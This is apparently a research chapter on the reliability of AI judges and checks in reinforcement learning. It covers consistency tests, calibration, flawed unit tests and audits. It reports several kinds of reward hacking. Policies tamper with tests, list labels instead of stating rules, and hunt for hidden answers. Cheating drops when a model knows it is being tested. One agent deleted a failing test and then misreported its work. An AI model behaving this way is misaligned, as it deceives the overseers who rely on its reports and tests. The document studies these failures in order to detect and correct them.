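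A program can help detect this kind of flattery. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over an unpaid bill, and a tester tells the model the same story twice, once as each flatmate. If the model has to end each answer by naming who is right, a program can compare the two names to check whether the model sided with the user both times. The comparison can't show who was right, and a model that always blamed the same flatmate would pass. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends combining reversed positions with questions that have known answers, and scoring agreement and correctness separately.

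## Checking the judge itself: consistency tests and training on answers that can be checked

The comparison between the two flatmates works even if nobody knows who should have paid the bill, because a fair answer can't depend on who is asking. Researchers can test a judge in the same way by swapping the order of two answers. If its preference changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Developers can also train the judge on questions with known answers, where its errors can be detected, and then use it to grade writing and advice. Neither method requires a right answer for the task the judge will grade.

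### Tests that need no right answer

Suppose a judge is grading answers to the warfarin question. A tester could try four kinds of consistency test:

| Test | What the tester does | What a reliable judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Shows the same two answers in the opposite order | Prefer the same answer |
| Paraphrase | Rewords an answer without changing its content | Give about the same score |
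| Transitivity | Asks for comparisons between A and B, B and C, and A and C | Prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C |
| Flip test | Makes an edit that ought to reverse the verdict, such as deleting the signs of bleeding | Reverse the verdict |

A program can swap the order of answers and look for contradictory preferences. Paraphrase and flip tests need a person or a model to edit the text. A careless paraphrase can change the meaning, and then a different score may be right.

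Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr made an early case for consistency tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), where they looked for mistakes in decisions that people can't easily grade. In one example, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

Failed tests put a lower limit on the judge's error rate. Suppose the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and one answer in each pair really is better. Whenever the preference changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If a share $f$ of the pairs fails, then

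$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{f}{2}$$

If 30 of 100 pairs fail, at least 30 of the 200 verdicts (15%) are wrong. The judge could be right about all 70 other pairs or wrong about all of them, so its error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

The order in which a judge sees the options can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter judge that chooses from a list of options. They normally ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. When they used only one order, the judge's accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on a set of questions about whether an answer was correct, and by 8.8 points on RM-Bench. A version of the same model that their company, FuturixAI, had trained to choose between options lost at most 0.8 points.

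An even simpler test is to ask the judge the same question several times. Zhang and colleagues asked for each verdict five times and measured agreement as the share of the ten pairs of verdicts that matched, so a four-to-one split counts as 60% agreement. Scores from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, and they changed less when the instructions became stricter or more lenient.

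Whether and when the judge explained its verdict also mattered. Verdicts without an explanation were the most repeatable. Verdicts followed by an explanation usually held up best under stricter or more lenient instructions, and they produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that explains first may write a mistaken explanation and then base its verdict on it.

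Greater consistency didn't make the verdicts more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, scores from 0 to 10 agreed with the majority of three stronger models less often than true-or-false verdicts did, in all four settings. The scores still produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. A larger model from the same family graded those policies, so preferences the two models share may explain part of the result.

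### Using a failed test

Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only a 40% chance when it comes second. A developer could discard this comparison, much as DeepSeek-AI dropped pairs without a clear average difference. But this mostly removes close comparisons. The answers in the remaining pairs may differ in obvious ways, such as length, and a reward model trained on them could learn to favour those features.

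Another option is to keep the comparison but give it less weight. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the judge's two estimates that A is better, a simple rule is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad w = |2\bar{p} - 1|$$

Here the average $\bar{p}$ is 0.65 and the weight $w$ is 0.3. If a judge always chose whichever answer came first, $p_1$ would be 1 and $p_2$ would be 0, so the comparison would have no weight.

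Group normalisation removes the scale of the rewards, so the developer has to apply the weight afterwards or skip dividing by the spread, as Agnihotri and Kapoor do.

A failed consistency test can also provide training data. A developer can train the judge on the same pair in both orders, with the same answer labeled better each time, to teach it to ignore the order. If the judge's preferences are circular, a person can resolve them. Training the judge on its own most consistent verdicts needs fewer labels, and Dash and colleagues included such verdicts when they trained one model as both policy and judge. But if the judge keeps making the same mistake, this training reinforces it.

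### Editing an answer until the verdict should change

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI use flip tests to write rubrics. After writing a criterion, the expert grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the expert looks for ambiguity in the wording and revises the criterion. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

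One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge rejected a poem for the phrase "his heart". The author changed the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables. The judge then correctly judged both a poem that met the criterion and one that broke it. For factual criteria, the authors include the correct answer in the criterion so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory.

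A criterion can pass a flip test and still reward the wrong thing. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A judge could reliably detect whether the answer lists beginners' vocabulary, but this user wouldn't need such a list. The people writing the criteria therefore first read several answers and describe in their own words what the user wants.

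After training on 1,000 of these prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on held-out prompts. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two instruction-following benchmarks that it had not trained on. These gains reflect the rubrics as a whole, so they don't show how much the flip test contributed.

*Reward Engine* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards for agents that use tools. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use and saves them. Any repaired reward must pass all the saved cases, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. The reward stays fixed while in use, so the policy cannot influence it, but an unanticipated loophole stays open until the next repair.

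### A consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass every order-swap test, because swapping two answers doesn't change their lengths. It would also pass every transitivity test, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A must be longer than C. It would usually pass paraphrase tests too, because most paraphrases are about as long as the original.

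A judge that favors longer answers can pass a flip test for the wrong reason. If a tester deletes the signs of bleeding from the warfarin answer, the answer gets both worse and shorter, so the judge correctly prefers the original. Adding 60 words of empty reassurance would reveal the bias, because the judge would prefer the longer answer even though it is worse. But the tester has to suspect a bias towards length before trying that edit.

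Making a judge more consistent could also make it easier to exploit. If a judge that accepted padding half the time starts accepting it every time, its false-positive rate doubles. So does its exposure, which Lyu and colleagues found predicts which error a policy exploits first. Consistency tests are good at finding erratic judges, but a policy can learn just as much from errors that a judge makes every time.

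### Kimi K2's closed loop

Questions with known answers can reveal errors a judge makes consistently, because its verdicts can be compared with the correct ones. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI used such questions while training a trillion-parameter model. For creative writing and other subjective requests, K2 writes several answers, then acts as its own critic by comparing them in pairs using rubrics. The resulting ranking provides the reward. The critic learned to make these comparisons from preference data before reinforcement learning began.

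During reinforcement learning, K2 also answers prompts with checkable solutions, and the Kimi Team uses these answers to keep updating the critic. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to an equation, and the wrong one sounds more confident. A program can identify the right solution, and training can then correct the critic if it preferred the wrong one. Ideally, the critic will also give less weight to a confident tone when it compares essays. Because the solutions come from the current version of K2, the critic learns from K2's latest behavior.

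A model that grades itself needs outside evidence because it can drift towards approving everything. This happened to the model that Dash and colleagues trained. K2's critic compares answers in pairs, so it can't approve them all, but it could still become biased towards whatever style the policy tends to produce.

For instruction following, K2's training uses programs to check some constraints and a judge to check others, as *VerIF* does. The Kimi Team added a "hack-check layer" to detect answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For example, a 400-word answer might end by claiming to be under 300 words. The report doesn't explain how this layer works or give its accuracy.

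Two of the critic's rules also target attempts to influence the grading. Answers must not open by praising the user or the question, and they must not explain why they are good. However, the Kimi Team warns that its rubrics may favour overconfident answers, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. Training on mathematics may do little to correct this, since a right solution to an equation rarely needs the kind of caveat that medical advice often requires.

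K2 did well on open-ended tasks. A judge preferred its creative writing to the baseline's in 85.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, in a public ranking based on more than 3,000 user votes. But these results reflect everything in K2's training, and the report doesn't compare versions of the model trained with and without the critic's updates.

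Moonshot AI kept developing the approach. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes judges that add detailed assessments to verified rewards for coding agents, search agents and chat assistants. The judges use several rubrics suited to different tasks, so that the policy can't concentrate on exploiting just one. The paper's description of the judges doesn't compare results with and without them. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge for the later Kimi K3 writes a rubric and then ranks the answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

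### Refitting a judge on executed results

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested the effect of updating a judge in a much simpler setting. Each task had a hidden program made of four operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The judge was a small statistical model that, without running a candidate program, predicted this reward from its operations and length.

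In each of ten rounds, the judge chose the 32 programs it rated highest out of 512 candidates. In one version, the researchers ran those 32 programs, added the results to the judge's training data and refitted the judge. In the other, the judge was never updated. Over 60 tasks, the average true reward of the judge's top choice started at 0.154 in both versions, then rose to 0.306 with refitting and fell to 0.125 without it. Refitting helps because the judge's top choices tend to include the programs it overrates most, and training on their actual results corrects those errors.

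A judge refitted on 150 programs it had selected to run did slightly better than one refitted on 1,500 random programs. The advantage of selecting programs disappeared when the researchers used real programming problems and a single judge for all of them. They ruled out several explanations but did not find the cause.

A larger simulation had about 10 billion possible programs. After 12 rounds, the true reward was 0.312 with the refitted version of a weak judge and 0.180 with the frozen version. For a stronger judge, the figures were 0.358 and 0.272. Refitting also helped when the search procedure detected each update and moved to kinds of program that the researchers had not yet run. The refitted judge overrated that procedure's best programs by 0.039 on average, compared with 0.264 for the frozen judge.

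The researchers then used GRPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs. The judge was again a simple statistical model. In two of the runs, the researchers refitted the judge every 25 steps on 10% of the policy's recent programs. The labels came from executing the programs in one run and from a language model's opinion in the other. The table gives averages over the last 25 of 400 steps and the highest true reward reached during training.

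| Source of the reward | Reward in training | True reward | Highest true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Judge refitted on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Judge refitted on executed results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen judge, the policy ended up writing useless programs about 17 tokens long while its training reward remained high. Refitting the judge on executed results prevented most of this collapse and took about a tenth as many program runs as rewarding the policy by execution throughout. The policy trained with the refitted judge still ended well below its best result, but so did the policy rewarded by execution, so exploitation may not explain the whole decline.

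Refitting on the language model's labels helped less. Those labels differed from the executed results by 0.321 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the judge was being trained on the language model's errors. Frequent updates are useful, but these results suggest that the source of the labels matters too. Each method was run only once, with a deliberately weak judge.

The researchers also expected to be able to tell from the size of the judge's errors on the executed programs when exploitation was getting worse. They predicted a correlation of at least 0.5 between those errors and the gap between training reward and true reward, but found only 0.06. Refitting repaired the judge, but the errors were not a reliable sign of worsening exploitation.

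Telling a judge about its past errors worked less well than training a second model to correct its scores. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade programs without running them. When they added a list of its past errors to the prompt, its average error on the programs it selected rose from 0.352 to 0.397. A small model trained on execution results to correct Claude's scores reduced the error to 0.146. Neither method improved the selections, perhaps because Claude's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

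### What calibration adds

A judge can rank answers correctly and still give misleading scores. Its scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Among all the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% should be correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by score:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

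$n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the band that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average score the judge gives to all answers in the band. If the judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.8 each and 60 are correct, the error is 0.2. A judge that gave each of those answers 0.6 would have no calibration error, but it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

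Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrate a judge by adjusting its raw probability $p$:

$$r = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labelled answers that four other models gave to mathematics problems. For their main judge, $a$ was 1.036 and $b$ was −0.556, so a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.36. They then kept these values fixed while training a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The judge never received the correct answers.

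The main judge was FuturixAI's trained version of the 27-billion-parameter model. For comparison, the researchers also used the original model with the same prompt, order averaging and calibration method. The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, after 100 steps on the full training set or 50 steps on problems it usually failed.

| Reward | Full training set (%) | Hard problems only (%) |
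|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Random rewards | 72.8 | |
| Original model as judge | 75.5 | |
| Specially trained judge | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Correct answers | 76.9 | 75.3 |

On the full training set, the specially trained judge worked as well as the correct answers as a source of reward. Its calibration error on the policy's answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the original model. Its average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of exploitation. But the difference between the policies trained with the two judges was within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration leads to a better policy. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so ranking them better within the group could not help.

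The judge became overconfident on hard problems, giving the policy's answers an average score of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. The labelled answers used for calibration covered a range of difficulties, and the adjustment was no longer accurate when most answers were wrong. A policy can cause the same problem by changing how it writes, so a judge that starts out calibrated may not stay calibrated. These results come from one run per reward, with a small policy and a much larger judge.

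Calibration also can't correct a preference for the wrong answer, because the adjustment never changes the order of two scores as long as $a$ is positive. If the judge scores the padded warfarin answer above the short one, the padded answer still ranks first afterwards.

Reddy M and Karmakar found that such an adjustment can make the worst errors larger. They fitted an adjustment to a language model judge's scores for programs, using the results of running the programs for half the problems. On the other half, it reduced the average error by 29.9%. But the judge underrated programs on average, so the adjustment raised its scores, including those for programs it already overrated. For the most overrated program on each problem, the average gap between the score and the true reward grew from 0.52 to 0.76. Since training favours overrated answers, reducing the average error may do little to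 prevent exploitation.

### From proofs to poems

Training a judge on proofs could make it better at judging poems, since both tasks require close reading. A judge that learns to find a step that contradicts an earlier one may also notice when a character in a story knows something she hasn't been told. Training on proofs can also teach a judge to distrust superficial features. If wrong solutions are often long, confident and full of technical terms, the judge can learn that none of these features guarantees quality, which is also true of essays.

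Training on proofs might help a critic reject some bad poems but give it little help in choosing between two competent ones, because much of what makes a poem good has no counterpart in a proof. Solved equations don't show whether an image is fresh or a line break works. Correct proofs can also be dull, and a contradiction that would invalidate a proof may be deliberate in a poem.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a small part of this argument by applying the calibration they had fitted on mathematics to four other fields. The table shows the calibration error before and after the adjustment.

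| Questions | Specially trained judge | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
| Many academic fields | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Instruction following | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The adjustment helped the specially trained judge in every field but helped the original model only in mathematics, so whether calibration transfers depends on both the judge and the tasks. Even the better judge was overconfident about code. Programs with a raw score above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time. Fitting the adjustment to 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error for code from 0.142 to 0.090. Anyone can collect such labels in these fields because the tasks have right answers. For poems, someone would first have to decide what a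 score of 0.9 means, perhaps that 90% of readers would prefer the poem to another.

Better scores on new problems don't guarantee better choices, even within one field. Reddy M and Karmakar also tried a more flexible correction that used features of the code and could change the judge's ranking, but it did not significantly improve the judge's choices on new programming problems. If learning from one set of programs doesn't reliably help a judge choose between programs for another task, it seems far from certain to help with poetry.

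A judge that is better at recognising correct answers isn't always better at choosing between two answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, their judge would give the correct one the higher score about 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. On RM-Bench, which asks for the better of two answers in chat, programming, mathematics and safety, the reward model was right 95.1% of the time and their judge 89.1%. This is only weak evidence about judging taste, because the two judges differ in size and design as well as training, and the programming and mathematics pairs also depend on correctness.

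Training a policy on one kind of checkable task can improve its performance on another. *Kimi K2.5* reports that training on visual tasks with checkable answers raised accuracy from 84.7% to 86.4% on a set of text-only questions from many fields. But both kinds of task have right answers, and the policy improved at answering questions, not at judging answers. Training on correctness transfers less well to general requests, as the earlier AlpacaEval 2 results showed.

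None of these experiments updates a judge on proofs and then measures how well it judges poems. A direct test would use two copies of a critic, one updated on checkable answers and one frozen. Researchers would train a policy on creative writing with each critic, then ask readers to compare the results blind. Planting a bias towards confidence or length in both critics beforehand would show whether training on checkable answers removes the bias, and whether it also disappears when the critic grades a poem.

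## Errors in the checks themselves, and correcting them by audit

Training a judge on executed programs or solved equations works only if the tests and answer keys are correct. People write these checks, sometimes hastily, and a policy can learn to exploit mistakes in them just as it exploits a judge's mistakes.

### How unit tests fail

Suppose the policy has to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and it earns a reward if the function passes a set of unit tests. These tests can give the wrong result in three ways.

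| Flaw | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test is wrong | It allows an error of one day, so a function that is always one day out passes | Correct the test |
| The tests are too narrow | They use five pairs of dates, and the function simply stores the five answers | Test more cases, or hidden ones |
| The policy can tamper with the tests | The function ends the test program early with the code that signals success | Run and score the tests where the policy's code can't change them |

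Wrong and narrow tests are common even in well-known benchmarks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shreshth Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. In 28.5% of the benchmark's tasks, the tests accepted an incorrect repair.

Tampering leaves clearer traces. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains policies on competition programming problems and uses a detector to count two kinds of tampering: ending the test run early, and adding a configuration file that changes how the testing software behaves. The researchers inspected 200 flagged submissions of each kind by hand and confirmed that all 400 were tampering. This shows the detector raises few false alarms, but it does not measure how much tampering the detector misses.

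The obvious remedy for narrow tests is to keep some tests hidden. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with a language model judge in a setting where agents could store the expected answers or edit the test files. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases of exploitation, and the hidden tests added little. A judge can therefore help protect a check, although this judge was used only to detect exploitation, and no policy was trained against it.

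Developers can also look for flaws before they use a check. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built BenchJack, which directs coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to score without doing the task. Not every flaw leads to exploitation. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit produced less exploitation than the researchers had expected.

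### How a good check becomes a bad one

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, and a check accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Accepted correct answers make up 19% of all answers (0.20 × 0.95), and accepted wrong ones 8% (0.80 × 0.10). The check therefore rewards 27% of answers, and about 70% of those are correct.

Now suppose the policy finds a trick that gets 60% of its wrong answers past the check. Accepted wrong answers rise to 48% of all answers. The check then rewards 67% of answers, and only 28% of those are correct.

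The average reward has more than doubled, but no answer has improved. A developer who still assumed the original error rates would conclude that 67% of the answers were now correct, because that would produce the same average reward. If the trick works every time, answers that use it get a higher average reward than correct answers, because the check rejects 5% of correct answers.

The 10% false-positive rate was accurate when someone measured it, but training has since changed which wrong answers the policy writes.

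### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of exploitation in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and the direction each one goes, and asks for a rule that explains the directions. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is that trains with a red car go east. The check tests whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

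Some models answered that train 0 goes east. This is true and passes the check, but it restates a label instead of giving a rule. When ten trains went east, these models listed all ten.

To expose these answers, the researchers renamed every train and car, kept properties such as colour the same, and applied each model's answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones.

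Models trained with verifiable rewards, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, produced shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers classify as trained without such rewards, produced none. The ten easier levels had 40 shortcuts and the ten harder ones had 458. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest.

GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has this car, or this one, or this one". Helff and colleagues suspect that training also rewards hiding the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model did this because the puzzle requires a rule.

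These model families differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the researchers also trained two copies of one model, changing only the check. The share of answers that passed only under the original names grew from midway through training onward with the original check, but stayed near zero when the renamed puzzles were the check.

The repair is simple because it requires knowing only that names shouldn't matter, not what the right rule is. It uses the same idea as swapping the order of two answers to test a judge. But it blocks only shortcuts that depend on names, and the study covers one kind of puzzle.

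### Damaging a perfect check

Arunkumar and colleagues took a check that makes no errors and damaged it in controlled ways to compare several flaws. In their tasks, a program allows or blocks an action by a software agent, depending on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. The policy has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so another program can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

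Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the exact reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of the features named in the explanation that matter. $R$ is the share of a smallest set of features sufficient to settle the decision that the explanation names. If three features settle the decision, naming only those three earns a reward of 1. Naming those three and five irrelevant ones gives $P = 3/8$ and $R = 1$, for a reward of 0.55.

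The researchers built seven damaged versions of this check. Before training, they measured how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each version for 150 steps and scored the results with the exact check. The policy started at 0.73. Two numbers in the last column come from two runs.

| Check | Flaw | Prefers the worse explanation (%) | Exact score after training |
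|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 50 | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the named features settle the decision | 21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | 13 | 0.69 |
| Random misreading | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 3 | 0.84, 0.81 |
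| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the program's rules | 2–4 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model | Uses a model to identify the named features | 9 | 0.87 |

With the sufficiency and recall-only checks, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of features it named rose from 5.1 to 8.6. On new cases, the sufficiency check gave a score of 0.94 to a policy whose exact score had fallen to 0.67.

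The decision-only check failed differently. It soon gave every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing.

Random misreading did about as much damage as the sufficiency check. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of answers. The noisy check's own scores fell during training, so a developer would notice a problem, whereas the reward rose with padding.

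Arunkumar and colleagues call a check optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average. They estimated the damage per unit of ranking error, counting only the training steps that had any effect, and found it 2.3 times as large for optimistic checks as for pessimistic ones. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty interval of 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency check reduced the exact score in all ten runs of that implementation, by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiments. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its size.

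Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a check on examples of known quality before training. If some errors are unavoidable, they recommend a check that wrongly rejects good answers over one that wrongly accepts bad ones. However, when a check is too harsh, group normalisation more strongly favours any bad answer that passes. They also cite experiments on school mathematics with random checking errors, in which wrongly rejecting answers did more harm than wrongly accepting them.

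The language model did no measurable harm in its single run. It only had to identify the features named in an explanation, which is much easier than judging an essay's quality.

### How often current models game their tests

The most recent comparison, the testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, the figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The scenarios cover more than unit tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using.

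In the same test, cheating rates appear to have fallen between some generations of models. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, with an uncertainty interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while its Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Rates from different tests are harder to compare. The earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models, which would look better than the rates of many newer models on Gray Swan's scenarios.

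Audits have found much more cheating on some difficult tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) described an audit of 1,518 cybersecurity runs by 22 models. When models were not instructed against cheating, 37.1% of their successful runs involved it. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, although they covered different sets of models and runs.

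*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested coding models on hard software problems in an environment designed to prevent cheating. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and others recovered deleted data or looked for hidden tests elsewhere on the computer. The study did not include OpenAI's models, which do best on Gray Swan's test.

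A low cheating rate can also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell models that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task.

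Records of real work avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then reported that it had converted the tests.

### What the reward can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theory of how a policy comes to exploit a check whose errors stay fixed. They divide answers into correct ones, accepted errors (wrong answers that pass the check) and rejected ones. To keep the theory simple, they assume that the check accepts every correct answer. If $p$ is the share of answers that pass and $q$ is the share of passing answers that are errors, the shares of correct answers and accepted errors are

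$$p_G = p(1 - q), \qquad p_H = pq$$

The average reward is $p$, whatever the value of $q$. Training can therefore raise the reward while correctness falls, which happens whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1 - q)\,\dot p$$

A dot means a rate of change. The left side is the loss of correct answers as errors make up a larger share of passing answers, and the right side is the gain from more answers passing. If half the answers pass and 30% of those are errors, 35% of all answers are correct. If the pass rate rises to 52% and the share of errors to 34%, only 34.3% are correct.

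To find out when errors take over, Moya and colleagues follow $z = \ln(p_H / p_G)$, which rises when accepted errors grow faster than correct answers:

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2\right]$$

Each $s$ is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of one group: correct answers ($s_G$), accepted errors ($s_H$) or rejected answers ($s_N$). The first term in the brackets is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes the policy prefer errors to correct answers. For example, a policy might learn a confident tone from correct answers and use it even more in wrong ones. The second term is never negative. It grows with $q$, because the more errors among the rewarded answers, the more training pushes towards errors.

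In the simplest case, there is one answer of each kind, and each has its own adjustable score. The equation then becomes

$$\dot z = (1 - p)(p_H - p_G)$$

Among answers that pass the check, whichever kind is already more common, correct or incorrect, increases relative to the other. In the earlier example, 19% of answers were correct and accepted and 8% were incorrect and accepted, so correct answers would increase relative to errors. After the policy found the trick, the figures were 19% and 48%, so errors would increase relative to correct answers. In a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so the result also depends on how the groups overlap.

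A developer can't detect the change from the training record alone, even if it contains every prompt, answer, reward and parameter. Suppose the same check is used in two worlds, one where all the accepted answers are correct and one where some are wrong. The check gives the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and produces the same answers. Any test based only on the record would therefore give the same result in both worlds and be wrong in one of them.

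By the same reasoning, no method that uses only this record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because in another possible world the two groups are swapped. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can't guarantee this either. Monitors can still be useful without this guarantee. Anyone who knows something about the task can exclude some of the possible worlds, as Helff and colleagues did by assuming that the names of trains don't matter.

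### Correcting training with audits

An audit supplies the missing information: someone reliable examines an accepted answer and decides whether it is correct. Moya and colleagues use these verdicts to adjust training itself, in a method they call projected audit correction. With randomly chosen audits, it works as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the check accepts some of the answers.
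2. An auditor grades a random sample of the accepted answers.
3. A program uses the errors found to estimate $h$, the direction of parameter change that would make accepted errors more common. If each accepted answer has a 25% chance of an audit, each error found counts four times, to stand in for errors that nobody audited.
4. The program removes any part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the direction in which ordinary training raises the reward:

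$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{g \cdot g}\,g$$

5. The policy's parameters move in the direction $g - \lambda h_\perp$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

The fourth step protects correct answers. Correct answers and accepted errors often share features, such as the required format, so training against the errors alone can make both rarer. Removing the part of $h$ along $g$ leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged. Since every passing answer is either correct or an accepted error, any reduction in accepted errors then comes with an equal gain in correct answers.

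Take an invented policy with only two parameters, with $g = (3, 0)$, $h = (1, 1)$ and $\lambda = 4$. The correction becomes $h_\perp = (0, 1)$, and the rates of change, in arbitrary units, are:

| Update | Accepted errors | Correct answers | All passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, $g$ | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Direct correction, $g - 4h$ | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| Projected correction, $g - 4h_\perp$ | −1 | +10 | +9 |

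If $\lambda$ were below 3 here, the correction would only slow the growth of errors. The guarantee also requires exact calculations, very small steps and audits that cover every accepted error. Partial audits can still work if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the errors they miss.

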